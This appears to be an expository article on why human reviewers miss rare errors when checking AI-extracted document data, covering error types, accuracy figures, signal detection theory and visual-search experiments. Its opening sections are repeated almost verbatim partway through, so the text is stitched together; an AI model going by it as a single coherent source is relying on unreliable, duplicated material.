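# The low-prevalence effect when people check highly accurate automated data extraction

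## What reviewers of extracted data do, and how rare their targets are

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people searching for targets to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Most research on the low-prevalence effect concerns images, such as luggage X-rays and mammograms. Checking automatically extracted data is a newer job that appears similar. Banks, insurers and hospitals use software to read documents and fill in databases, and they pay people to check the entries. If the software gets 98 or 99 of every 100 entries right, a checker mostly sees correct entries, and errors are rare targets. Whether checkers miss errors for the same reason that screeners miss weapons depends partly on how rare the errors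 are, which can't be determined from the accuracy figure alone.

### The task

Someone applying for a home loan, for example, sends scans of a payslip, some bank statements and an identity card. Software, now often a vision-language model (an AI model that accepts page images as well as text), returns a list of fields, which are single extracted values such as a date of birth, an employer's name or a gross monthly income. An application like this might yield forty fields. The reviewer sees the fields on one side of the screen and the page on the other. For each field, the reviewer finds where the value should be on the page, compares the two, and either confirms the extracted value or types the correct one.

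The American mortgage trade has a name for this, "stare and compare". ICE Mortgage Technology's *The exception-based underwriting playbook* (2026) describes underwriters who check names, dates and amounts across several screens against the data in the loan system. (The company sells software meant to reduce such work, so it has no reason to flatter the practice.)

Reviewers doing identity checks often cannot choose what to check. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the "know your customer" files of OCBC, a bank in Singapore, where regulations require analysts to confirm or correct every extracted field before it is used in a decision. The files contain scanned documents in English, Indonesian and Chinese, from payslips of one to three pages to audit reports of more than eighty. The model may add a remark beside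 a value that looks ambiguous; otherwise a wrong value looks just like a right one. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a second team at OCBC, describes manual verification as the largest part of the cost of processing a document in most financial institutions. It counts even one undetected transposed amount or misread account number as a critical error.

### What can be wrong with a field

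The simplest error is a wrong value, such as 4,380 in the field when the payslip shows 4,830. The software can also read a value correctly but take it from the wrong place, entering net pay as gross pay or a card's issue date as the date of birth. An omission is a field left blank when the page has an answer. The opposite error is an entry in a field that the page leaves blank.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, ran 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents and found all of these. Systems picked the wrong one of several similar dates or amounts, attached values to the wrong column under a merged table header, dropped rows from long lists, and invented entries for empty boxes on dense forms. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, describe a model that read a message about a "sex education seminar"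 and entered "sex" in the field for a person's sex, an error no human typist would make.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A reviewer can see a misread digit by comparing the value on the screen with the one in the document. A value taken from the wrong place can pass the same check, because the number does appear on the page, and a reviewer who looks for the number instead of the label will find it and move on. A dropped row leaves nothing on the screen to compare, so the reviewer has to start from the document and look for what is missing from the list, which is slower and less natural.

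The evidence is mixed on which kind of error is more common. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) compares hand-written matching rules with a language model on the same damaged transcriptions. Where the rules left a blank, the language model tended to fill in the nearest term from its vocabulary, which is worse for a reviewer because a blank is easier to notice. In contrast, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 384 fields from surgical papers and attributed most errors to omitted minor details. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that on long documents, systems lost whole records more often than they misread them. Document length and the layout of the form probably matter as much as the model.

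### Rarity, complacency and fatigue

Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain a target, which here means the share of fields or documents that contain an error. A miss is an error that the reviewer passes as correct, and the miss rate is the share of all errors that are missed. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. The residual error rate is the share of fields still wrong after review.

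Suppose software fills in 10,000 fields and gets 99% of them right, leaving 100 errors. A reviewer who misses 20 of them brings the error rate down to 0.2%, or 0.3% if the reviewer also "corrects" ten values that were already right. Now suppose a better model halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer, seeing so few, misses 40% of them instead of 20%. Twenty errors still get through, so the better model hasn't made the final data more accurate. People won't necessarily behave like this, but the possibility is why a bank should care about the effect.

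Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare, but two other causes are easy to confuse with rarity. One is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has been reliable. The other is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less as a monitoring session goes on. Highly accurate extraction creates the conditions for all three at once, because errors are rare, reviewers come to trust the software, and they work through long stretches without errors.

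Low prevalence, the vigilance decrement and automation complacency are still separate explanations for missed errors. A luggage screener can miss targets because they are rare, even when no machine has already cleared the bag. A reviewer in the first ten minutes of a shift may miss an error because errors are rare, but time on task is an unlikely cause that early. Complacency depends on where the values came from, so someone who would check a trainee's typing line by line may skim the software's output, even if both contain one error in a hundred. The remedies also differ, since a rest break addresses only the vigilance decrement. ICE Mortgage Technology blames costly errors on the fatigue of staff who review hundreds of data points, but it offers no data that would rule out the other two explanations.

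### What "98 to 99 percent accurate" means

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between precision and recall. Precision is the share of the values the software extracts that are right, and recall is the share of the values it should have extracted that it got right. Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues report both in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, where the Anthropic model, since superseded, extracted 117,889 data points from cancer research papers. Precision was 98.2% and recall was 96.6%. On the ordinary definitions, that means about 2,100 extracted values were wrong, and there were about 4,100 true values that the model left out or got wrong. A reviewer who checks only the extracted values works at an error prevalence of 1.8% and never sees many of the omissions.

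Scores of 98 to 99% are hard to find for financial documents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system for finance documents scored 96.3% and the best for mortgage closing disclosures scored 95.9%. These are F1 scores, an average of precision and recall that leans towards the lower of the two. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells the system with the best overall score. The OCBC pipeline of Han and colleagues got 87.27% of fields right on 120 real customer documents, with 96.92% on payslips and 83.95% on financial statements. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) gives 90.6% precision and 89.3% recall on 500 reports, spreadsheets, charts and policy documents.

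There are higher scores, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM* (Lazebnyi, Tereshkina and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98.7% on 45 financial documents. It also gives percentages of documents that don't correspond to any whole number out of 45, so I would put little weight on the score.

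## What reviewers of extracted data do, and how rare their targets are

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Most research on the effect concerns pictures, such as X-rays of luggage or mammograms. Checking extracted data is a newer job that looks similar. Banks, insurers and hospitals use software to read documents and fill in databases, and they pay people to check the result. If the software gets 98 or 99 of every 100 entries right, checkers mostly see correct entries, and errors are rare targets. Whether checkers then miss errors for the same reason that screeners miss weapons depends in part on how rare the errors are, which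 can't be determined from the accuracy figure alone.

### The task

Someone applying for a home loan, for example, sends scans of a payslip, bank statements and an identity card. Software, now often a vision-language model (an AI model that accepts page images as well as text), extracts a list of fields, which are single values such as a date of birth, an employer's name or a gross monthly income. An application like this might yield forty fields. The reviewer sees the fields and the page side by side on screen, finds where each value should be on the page, compares the two, and either confirms the extracted value or types the right one.

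The American mortgage trade has a name for this, "stare and compare". ICE Mortgage Technology's *The exception-based underwriting playbook* (2026) describes underwriters who check names, dates and amounts across several screens against the data in the loan system. (The company sells software meant to reduce such work, so it has no reason to flatter the practice.)

*A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "know your customer" identity checks at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Regulation requires analysts to confirm or correct every extracted field before anyone bases a decision on it. The files are scans in English, Indonesian and Chinese, ranging from payslips of one to three pages to audit reports of more than eighty. The model may add a remark beside an ambiguous value, but otherwise a wrong value looks just like a right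 one. According to *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a second team at the bank, manual verification is the largest part of the cost of processing a document in most financial institutions. The paper counts even one transposed amount or misread account number that goes undetected as a critical error.

### What can be wrong with a field

The simplest kind of error is a wrong value, such as 4,380 in the field when the payslip shows 4,830. The software can also read a value correctly but take it from the wrong place, entering net pay in the field for gross pay, or a card's date of issue in the field for date of birth. An omission is a blank field where the page has an answer. The software may also fill in a field that the page leaves blank.

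*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 extraction systems on 370 business documents and listed the typical failures. Systems pick the wrong date or amount from several similar ones, attach values to the wrong column under a merged table header, drop rows from long lists, and invent entries for empty boxes on dense forms. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes an error that few human typists would make. Given a message about a "sex education seminar", a model filled in the field for a person's sex with the word "sex".

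Reviewers have to check for each of these errors differently. They can catch a misread digit by comparing the extracted value with the document. The same comparison can miss a value taken from the wrong place, because the number does appear on the page, and a reviewer who looks for the number instead of the label will find it and move on. A dropped row leaves nothing on the screen to compare, so the reviewer has to start from the document and look for what is missing from the list, which is slower.

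The evidence on which kind of error is more common is mixed. *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026) compares hand-written matching rules with a language model on the same imperfect transcriptions. For short or specialist terms, where the rules left a blank, the language model tended to put in the nearest term from its vocabulary. This is worse for a reviewer because a blank is easier to notice. But in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each fill in 384 fields from surgical papers, and attributed most errors to omitted minor details. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that on long documents, systems lost whole records more often than they misread them. The length and layout of the document probably affect which kind of error is more common as much as the model does.

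### Rarity, complacency and fatigue

Prevalence is the share of checked items that contain a target, which here means the share of fields or documents that contain an error. A miss is an error that the reviewer passes as correct, and the miss rate is the share of all errors that are missed. A false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. The residual error rate is the share of fields that are still wrong after review.

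Suppose software fills in 10,000 fields and gets 99% of them right, leaving 100 errors. A reviewer who misses 20 of them brings the error rate down to 0.2%, or 0.3% if the reviewer also wrongly changes ten correct values. Now suppose a better model halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer misses 40% of them instead of 20% because they are rarer. Twenty errors still get through, so the better model has not reduced the number that remain after review. Reviewers may not behave this way, but the possibility that they do is why a bank should care about the effect.

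Reviewers may miss an error because errors are rare, but two other causes are easily confused with rarity. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has been reliable. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over the course of a monitoring session. Highly accurate extraction can lead to all three at once, because errors are rare, reviewers come to trust the software, and they work for long stretches without an error to find.

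Rarity, fatigue and complacency are still separate explanations for missed errors. A luggage screener can miss a target because targets are rare, even when no machine has already declared the bag clean. A reviewer in the first ten minutes of a shift may also miss an error because errors are rare, but fatigue is an unlikely cause that early. Complacency depends on where the values came from. Someone who would check a trainee's typing line by line may skim the software's output, even if both contain one error in a hundred. ICE Mortgage Technology blames costly errors on the fatigue of staff who review hundreds of data points, but offers no data that would exclude the other two explanations.

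### What "98 to 99 percent accurate" means

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between precision and recall. Precision is the share of the values the software delivers that are correct. Recall is the share of the values it should have delivered that it delivered correctly. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, by Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, reports both for an older Anthropic model that extracted 117,889 data points from cancer research papers. Precision was 98.2% and recall was 96.6%. By these definitions, about 2,100 of the delivered values were wrong, and the model left out or got wrong about 4,100 true values. A reviewer who checks only the delivered values works at an error prevalence of 1.8% and cannot catch pure omissions.

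Scores between 98 and 99% are hard to find for financial documents. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the system with the best overall score, the highest F1 scores were 96.3% for finance documents and 95.9% for mortgage closing disclosures. F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls closer to the lower of the two. The OCBC pipeline of Han and colleagues extracted 87.27% of fields correctly from 120 real customer documents, with 96.92% for payslips and 83.95% for financial statements. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) reports 90.6% precision and 89.3% recall on 500 reports, spreadsheets, charts and policy documents.

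Some papers report higher figures, but on weaker evidence. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using LLM* (Lazebnyi, Tereshkina and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% on 45 financial documents, but it also gives percentages of documents that don't correspond to any whole number out of 45, so the score deserves little weight. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (Vasudevan and Natarajan, 2026) reports near-perfect extraction of three fields from one issuer's credit card statements. Auditors validated 20 statements, or 60 values. Even if all 60 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%, at 95% confidence.

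So 98 to 99% is the accuracy in a favourable case, such as a short document on a standard template. A careful person working unaided is about as accurate. In *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), a research assistant filled in 185 fields by hand from each of 49 ultrasound reports and got 98.4% of the fields right.

An average over fields also hides which fields have the most errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, working from machine-read text of synthetic bank cheques, scored 0.994 out of 1 on the amount and 0.769 on the date. A person checking these cheques would rarely find a wrong amount but would often find a wrong date.

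### Fields and documents

If a document has *n* fields and the software extracts each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then the whole document is correct with probability *p*ⁿ and contains at least one error with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 40 fields, about 33% of documents contain an error when per-field accuracy is 99%, and about 55% when it is 98%.

| Fields per document | Documents with an error, at 99% field accuracy | Documents with an error, at 98% field accuracy |
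|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because a crooked scan or an unfamiliar template can cause errors in many fields at once. In 1,000 documents with 40 fields each, 99% field accuracy means 400 errors. About 330 documents contain at least one error if the errors are independent, but only 50 do if each affected document has eight, which leaves 95% of documents without errors.

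Goh and Mueller report accuracy both by field and by document, which makes it possible to check whether errors cluster in the same documents. On short texts with 56 possible fields of personal data, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right and 46% of documents entirely right. Independent errors would have left only about 30% of documents error-free, so the errors cluster somewhat. (Most of the 56 fields should be blank, and correct blanks count as successes, so accuracy on the values themselves must be lower than 97.9%.) On financial texts with seven fields, the same model got 94.9% of fields and 70% of documents right, close to the 69% of documents expected if errors were independent, so the amount of clustering varies with the material.

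Accuracy varied markedly among the ultrasound reports. The best of the three models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 86% accuracy, but it fell below 65% on a few reports with odd formatting or many negated findings. They warn that a reviewer used to occasional errors may overlook a report in which a third of the values are wrong, though they did not test this. Such a report might instead be easier to catch, because sixty errors give the reviewer sixty chances to notice a problem, but this would not help a reviewer who has stopped looking closely at reports.

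Whether errors are rare therefore depends on what the reviewer is deciding. The analysts at OCBC confirm each field, so the relevant prevalence for them is the share of fields that are wrong. A reviewer with one "approve" button for the whole file has to decide whether anything in it is wrong. If a file has 40 fields, 98% of fields are correct and errors are independent, more than half of files contain an error, so the target is not rare. If the same errors occur in clusters of eight, one file in ten contains an error.

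Reviewers also meet errors more often than the software's overall accuracy would suggest when fields are sorted first, as in Jin and colleagues' method, which automatically approves the fields that look safest and sends only the rest to people. Even when no human is involved, the pass rate depends on whether the check applies to a whole response or to each output in it. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, ran automatic checks on what four language model set-ups had extracted from 12,398 sections of company reports. When one failed output meant rejecting the whole response, 77.6% of the sections passed in all four set-ups. When each output was judged separately, 98.6% yielded a usable answer on the economic shocks a company had met.

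Reviewers may not work in the official unit, either. In the study by Kasireddy and colleagues, extraction with human verification took 64.5 minutes per article, compared with 4.5 minutes for the model alone, so the human work took about an hour. If the 117,889 data points came from the 20 test articles, as the abstract implies, the reviewers had about 0.6 seconds for each. That is too short to compare a value with its source, so they must have taken in rows or whole tables at a glance. The error rate that mattered for them was therefore the share of rows or tables that contained an error.

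## Theories of why rare targets are missed

A reviewer who approves a wrong value may have checked it against the page and judged it correct, or may never have checked it. Signal detection theory explains how rarity can affect that judgment. Later models of visual search add a rule for when people stop looking.

### Signal detection theory

Suppose the software has read a handwritten 7 as a 1 in a faint scan. The reviewer looks at the stroke and has some sense, weak or strong, that the entry doesn't match. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the basic assumption that an observer reduces all such evidence to a single number. The number varies even when the true answer stays the same, because scans differ and the observer's attention changes. The numbers for many correct fields form a bell curve, and those for many wrong fields form a second bell curve with a higher average. The two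 curves overlap, so some correct fields look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the wrong-field and correct-field curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the reviewer can't tell wrong fields from correct ones, and at 3 the curves overlap only a little. The criterion is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before reporting an error. The miss rate is the share of the wrong-field curve below the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the correct-field curve above it. Raising the criterion therefore leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and only a higher d′ can reduce both.

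Wixted (2026) shows why sensitivity and criterion should be kept separate. He imagines two people who study some faces and later try to pick them out from among new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, while the other recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. Both have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2), but the second person is readier to say "yes". Their average accuracy, 84% for the first and 74% for the second, would wrongly suggest that the first has the better memory.

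Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. If *H* is the share of targets that a person reports and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion c is zero at the midpoint between the two curves, and it is positive for someone who is reluctant to report a target.

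A miss rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is bad at telling wrong values from right ones or just needs a lot of evidence before calling a value wrong (a high criterion). A raised criterion doesn't prove that rarity is the cause either, because the vigilance decrement, the drop in detection as a task goes on, can also involve a raised criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes and not because their sensitivity falls.

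### The best criterion when errors are rare

The theory also gives the criterion that a perfectly rational reviewer would choose. Let *p* be the prevalence of errors. Before the reviewer looks at a field, the odds that it is correct are (1 − *p*) to *p*. The evidence then changes these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be from a wrong field than from a correct one. Reporting an error has a cost if the field was correct, and passing the field has a cost if it was wrong. The expected cost of reporting is lower than that of passing when the likelihood ratio is greater than

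β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If both curves are normal and equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times that point's distance from the midpoint. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β / d′.

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 3, for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally costly.

| Prevalence of errors | β | Best criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
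|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.30 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling wrong values from right ones in every row, and only the criterion differs. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer using the best criterion misses half of the errors.

This sounds perverse until one counts the mistakes. In 10,000 fields with 100 errors, the reviewer in the bottom row misses 51 errors and wrongly flags 12 correct fields, which makes 63 mistakes. A reviewer who kept the criterion at the midpoint would miss only 7 errors but would wrongly flag 661 correct fields. Missing more of the rare targets can therefore be the best policy for someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible. A bank that scored its reviewers on the percentage of fields they judged correctly would be rewarding exactly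 this. (It would also give 99% to someone who approved everything unread.)

The harm done by a miss can offset the rarity of targets. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β at 1% prevalence is 1 again and the criterion returns to the midpoint, which lowers the miss rate to 6.7% but produces those 661 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best criterion misses 23% of errors and produces about 117 false alarms. Landy points out that baggage screeners and radiologists face conflicting pressures, since the rarity of targets favors a high criterion and the harm of a miss favors a low one, and that people seem ill-equipped to choose the best criterion when prevalence is far from 50%.

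People who miss rare targets are not necessarily calculating how to maximise correct answers. Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence. If they made false alarms about as often, their d′ was near 3, and maximising correct answers at 1% prevalence would have meant missing 51% of targets. They missed only 30%, so they shifted towards that optimum but did not reach it.

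Schwark and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest a simpler rule that fits about as well: people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. At 50% prevalence, this puts the criterion midway between the target and non-target distributions. At 1%, with a d′ of 3, it implies a miss rate of about 37%, which is closer to the observed 30% than the "rational" figure. One comparison with an assumed d′ can't show which rule people follow, and they may follow neither.

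There is better evidence that the criterion moves at all. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled laboratory studies and found a large criterion shift with no reliable loss of sensitivity. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right.

Some researchers attribute the shift to a change in where the decision process starts. On this view, a person looking at an item gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor" (a harmless item). *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that when targets are rare, the process starts nearer to the "distractor" boundary, so a person needs less evidence to dismiss an item and more to report it. The starting point depends on the prevalence that people expect, from experience or from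 instructions, even if that expectation is wrong.

### When to stop looking

Signal detection theory treats each trial as one judgment, but a screener checking a suitcase has to decide which of its many objects to look at and when to stop searching. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that prevalence affects two separate thresholds.

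In one model, the searcher examines an item and compares the evidence that it is a target with a criterion. If the evidence is strong enough, the searcher reports a target and stops. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another item, and a quitting threshold sets how long the search can continue before the searcher answers "absent". When targets become rare, the criterion rises and the quitting threshold falls, so people dismiss more of the targets they look at and look at fewer items.

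Wolfe and Van Wert tested this against a simpler idea, that people make mistakes because they answer quickly whenever one answer is very common. They gave people a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. The very common "present" answers did not speed up, as they should have if the simpler idea were right. Instead, the rare "absent" answers became much slower, and false alarms rose. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" followed the wave, while d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

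The two thresholds lead to different kinds of miss. Peltier and Becker (2016) call a miss a selection error if the person never inspected the target, and an identification error if the person inspected it without recognising it. If *s* is the chance that a searcher inspects the target and *h* is the chance of recognising it once inspected, then

miss rate = 1 − *s* × *h*.

Evidence for the quitting threshold comes mostly from how long people search before they answer "absent". In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, people viewing still displays took 3.94 seconds on average when targets were rare and 4.20 seconds when they were more common. The difference was modest and only just reached significance on a one-tailed test.

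The quitting threshold depends on how quickly people find targets as well as on how rare targets are. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments in which researchers controlled how soon people found a target by secretly inserting it into the display during the search. When targets turned up early, people gave up on displays without a target more than three seconds sooner than in a control experiment, a drop of 25%. Eye tracking showed that they also inspected fewer items than when targets turned up later. People apparently learn how long a successful search takes and stop soon after that point.

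Stopping a search early can be reasonable. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop as a trade-off between the time saved and the risk of missing the target. The rarer the target, the less likely an extra second of searching is to find it.

### Habit and attention

Some misses may be errors in pressing the key rather than in judgment. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row may press it again even as they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in their low-prevalence searches were errors of this kind, and that people caught their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of high miss rates.

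The conclusion that habitual motor responses cause the prevalence effect has not held up in general, though the habit is real. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts a bias in the motor response as the cause only "in some circumstances". Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, compared ordinary searches with passive ones, in which the images appeared in rapid succession. A viewer can't end such a sequence early, so a quitting threshold can't explain the misses in it. As their title indicates, they attribute the misses at least partly to perception.

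Another explanation is that people become more selective about which items they inspect when targets are rare. In many models of search, a quick first impression of the whole display gives each item an activation, which is higher the more the item resembles the target. People inspect items in order of activation, starting with the highest, and ignore any below a threshold. If this threshold rises when targets are rare, people never inspect a target that only roughly matches what they have in mind.

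*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds* supports this account for displays that change continuously. People keep watching these displays and respond only when they see a target, so they never answer "absent" and move on. They still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and stopping the search early can't explain those misses.

### Applying the models to documents

Researchers built these models for pictures, so applying them to extracted data is an inference. It calls for caution because, as the full title of *No stone unturned* states, prevalence effects differ between visual search and interactive search, where people handle objects to find a target. A reviewer who scrolls through an audit report and opens one page after another is doing something between the two.

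The models suggest that skipped comparisons should matter more than uncertainty about whether to report an error. Most wrong values are obvious once a reviewer has compared them with the page, as when a field contains 52,000 and the page shows 25,000. In signal detection terms, d′ is very high, which makes the reviewer's criterion for reporting an error far less important. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and prevalence is 1%, the best criterion misses 51% of errors at a d′ of 3 but only 6% at a d′ of 5. If reviewers miss a third of plain typed errors, excessive caution about reporting them is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

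Suppose a reviewer compares 70% of the fields and catches 95% of the errors in them. The reviewer catches 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, of all errors and misses 33.5%. Of every 100 errors, 30 are missed because the reviewer never compared the field, and only 3.5 because the reviewer compared it and judged wrongly. Perfect judgment would therefore reduce the miss rate only to 30%, while comparing every field at the same level of judgment would reduce it to 5%.

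Reviewers are more tempted to skip comparisons as the software improves. If a comparison takes ten seconds and one field in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds an error about every 100 seconds. If one field in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer finds one about every 17 minutes. Each comparison takes effort immediately, while the harm from a missed error falls on the bank or its customer, perhaps months later.

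Requiring a click on every field does not solve this, because a reviewer can click without comparing the value to the source. The motor account suggests that it could even make things worse, since a reviewer who confirms 99 values for each one corrected is practising the response that lets errors through. A reviewer may also compare only part of a value. Someone who checks only the first digit and the length of a number will accept 4,380 in place of 4,830. And if most of the errors a reviewer finds can be spotted in a second, the experiments with inserted targets suggest that the reviewer will learn to spend about a second on each field.

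The 33.5% miss rate applies only if the skipped fields are as likely to be wrong as the rest. A reviewer who knows where the software tends to make errors may skip the fields that are less likely to be wrong. On the synthetic cheques described earlier, for example, it would make sense to spend the time on dates rather than amounts. If the 30% of fields that a reviewer skips contain only 10% of the errors, the miss rate falls to 14.5%. But a new version of the software may make errors in different fields.

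The original search model fits omissions best, because the reviewer has to search the document itself to find a dropped row. The quitting threshold then has its usual meaning, the point at which the reviewer decides that the list is complete. Nothing on the screen draws attention to a missing row or a plausible wrong number, whereas an impossible date might stand out.

Skipping could mislead anyone who applies the signal detection formulas to a reviewer's overall results. If the reviewer has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% on the fields they compare, d′ is 4.7 and c is 0.7. If they skip 30% of fields at random, both rates fall by 30%, and the formulas give a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 1.4. The reviewer would appear less sensitive and more reluctant to report errors, although their individual judgments had not changed. Early stopping would lower measured sensitivity in the same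 way, so it is hard to explain the misses in laboratory searches by early stopping alone, because sensitivity stays steady there. A shift in the criterion probably explains much of the effect in those searches.

The criterion should also matter for documents when a comparison is uncertain. Ambiguous handwriting is the clearest case, because a reviewer can look carefully at a stroke and still not know whether it is a 1 or a 7. With a d′ of 2, 1% prevalence, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion would miss 90% of such errors. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, study a similar problem in displays that people can see only in part. In a conference abstract on the same question, Lee and Vilares report that 56 people broadly followed the Bayesian pattern of relying more on prior expectations when the evidence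 is poorer. If reviewers do the same, those who trust the software would rely on it most where the writing is hardest to read.

Whether a reviewer catches a value taken from the wrong place can also depend on the reviewer's criterion. A payslip may show "basic pay", "taxable pay" and "total pay", and the reviewer has to decide whether the software extracted the one that the bank means by gross income. A reviewer who demands strong evidence before overruling the software will accept a doubtful value. If the reviewer finds the number on the page but never reads its label, however, the miss counts as a skipped comparison.

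For doubtful fields, the prevalence in the formula should be the error rate for that kind of field, not the overall error rate. Software that misreads 1% of all fields might misread 20% of faint handwritten digits. With a d′ of 2, the best criterion misses 38% of errors at 20% prevalence, compared with 90% at 1% prevalence. A reviewer can benefit from this difference only by treating faint digits as a separate group with its own error rate.

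## Laboratory experiments on searching for rare targets

The miss rates of 7% at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence come from *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people crowded displays of objects, somewhat like airport baggage scans, and asked whether each display contained a target. They told people after every answer whether they were right.

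Wolfe and colleagues argue that the misses happen because a run of correct "absent" answers makes people answer faster and faster, until they give up in less time than it usually takes to find a target. But people who answer that fast may also press "absent" out of habit just as they notice the target.

### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff tested for such slips in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables in displays of 3 to 18 grey, partly blurred photographs. Each person did 200 trials with a tool in half of the displays, 200 with a tool in 10%, and 1,000 with a tool in 2%. The display vanished as soon as they answered. Ten participants could press a correction key during the next trial to reverse their last answer.

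| Displays with a tool | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, the ten people with a correction key saw 200 tools between them. They missed about 54 at first, then corrected about 34 of those misses. Misses made up 94% of all corrections. People without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, since they slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing a rare target, even though nobody had told them about the miss.

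The correction key clearly reduced the effect of prevalence but may not have removed it. The miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff treat this as no effect because the difference was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Their results also show that a raised criterion is hard to interpret, because a habit of pressing "absent" can produce the same numbers as a stricter standard of evidence. For the group without the key, the average miss and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from 0.6 at 50% prevalence to 1.0 at 10% and 1.4 at 2%. (These values are rough, because the group made only a handful of false alarms at each level.) Such a rise in c would usually be taken to mean that people demand more evidence when targets are rare, but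 the group with the key corrected most of its misses of rare targets as soon as it had the chance.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009) that the prevalence effect persisted when people searching realistic luggage images could correct their answers. The difficulty of the task may explain the difference. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, notes that later studies found only a marginal benefit from correction when the search was hard. A hammer among toys and birds is easy to recognise, so someone who presses the wrong key may realise it at once. In a cluttered bag, the searcher may never notice the weapon and so have no reason to correct the answer.

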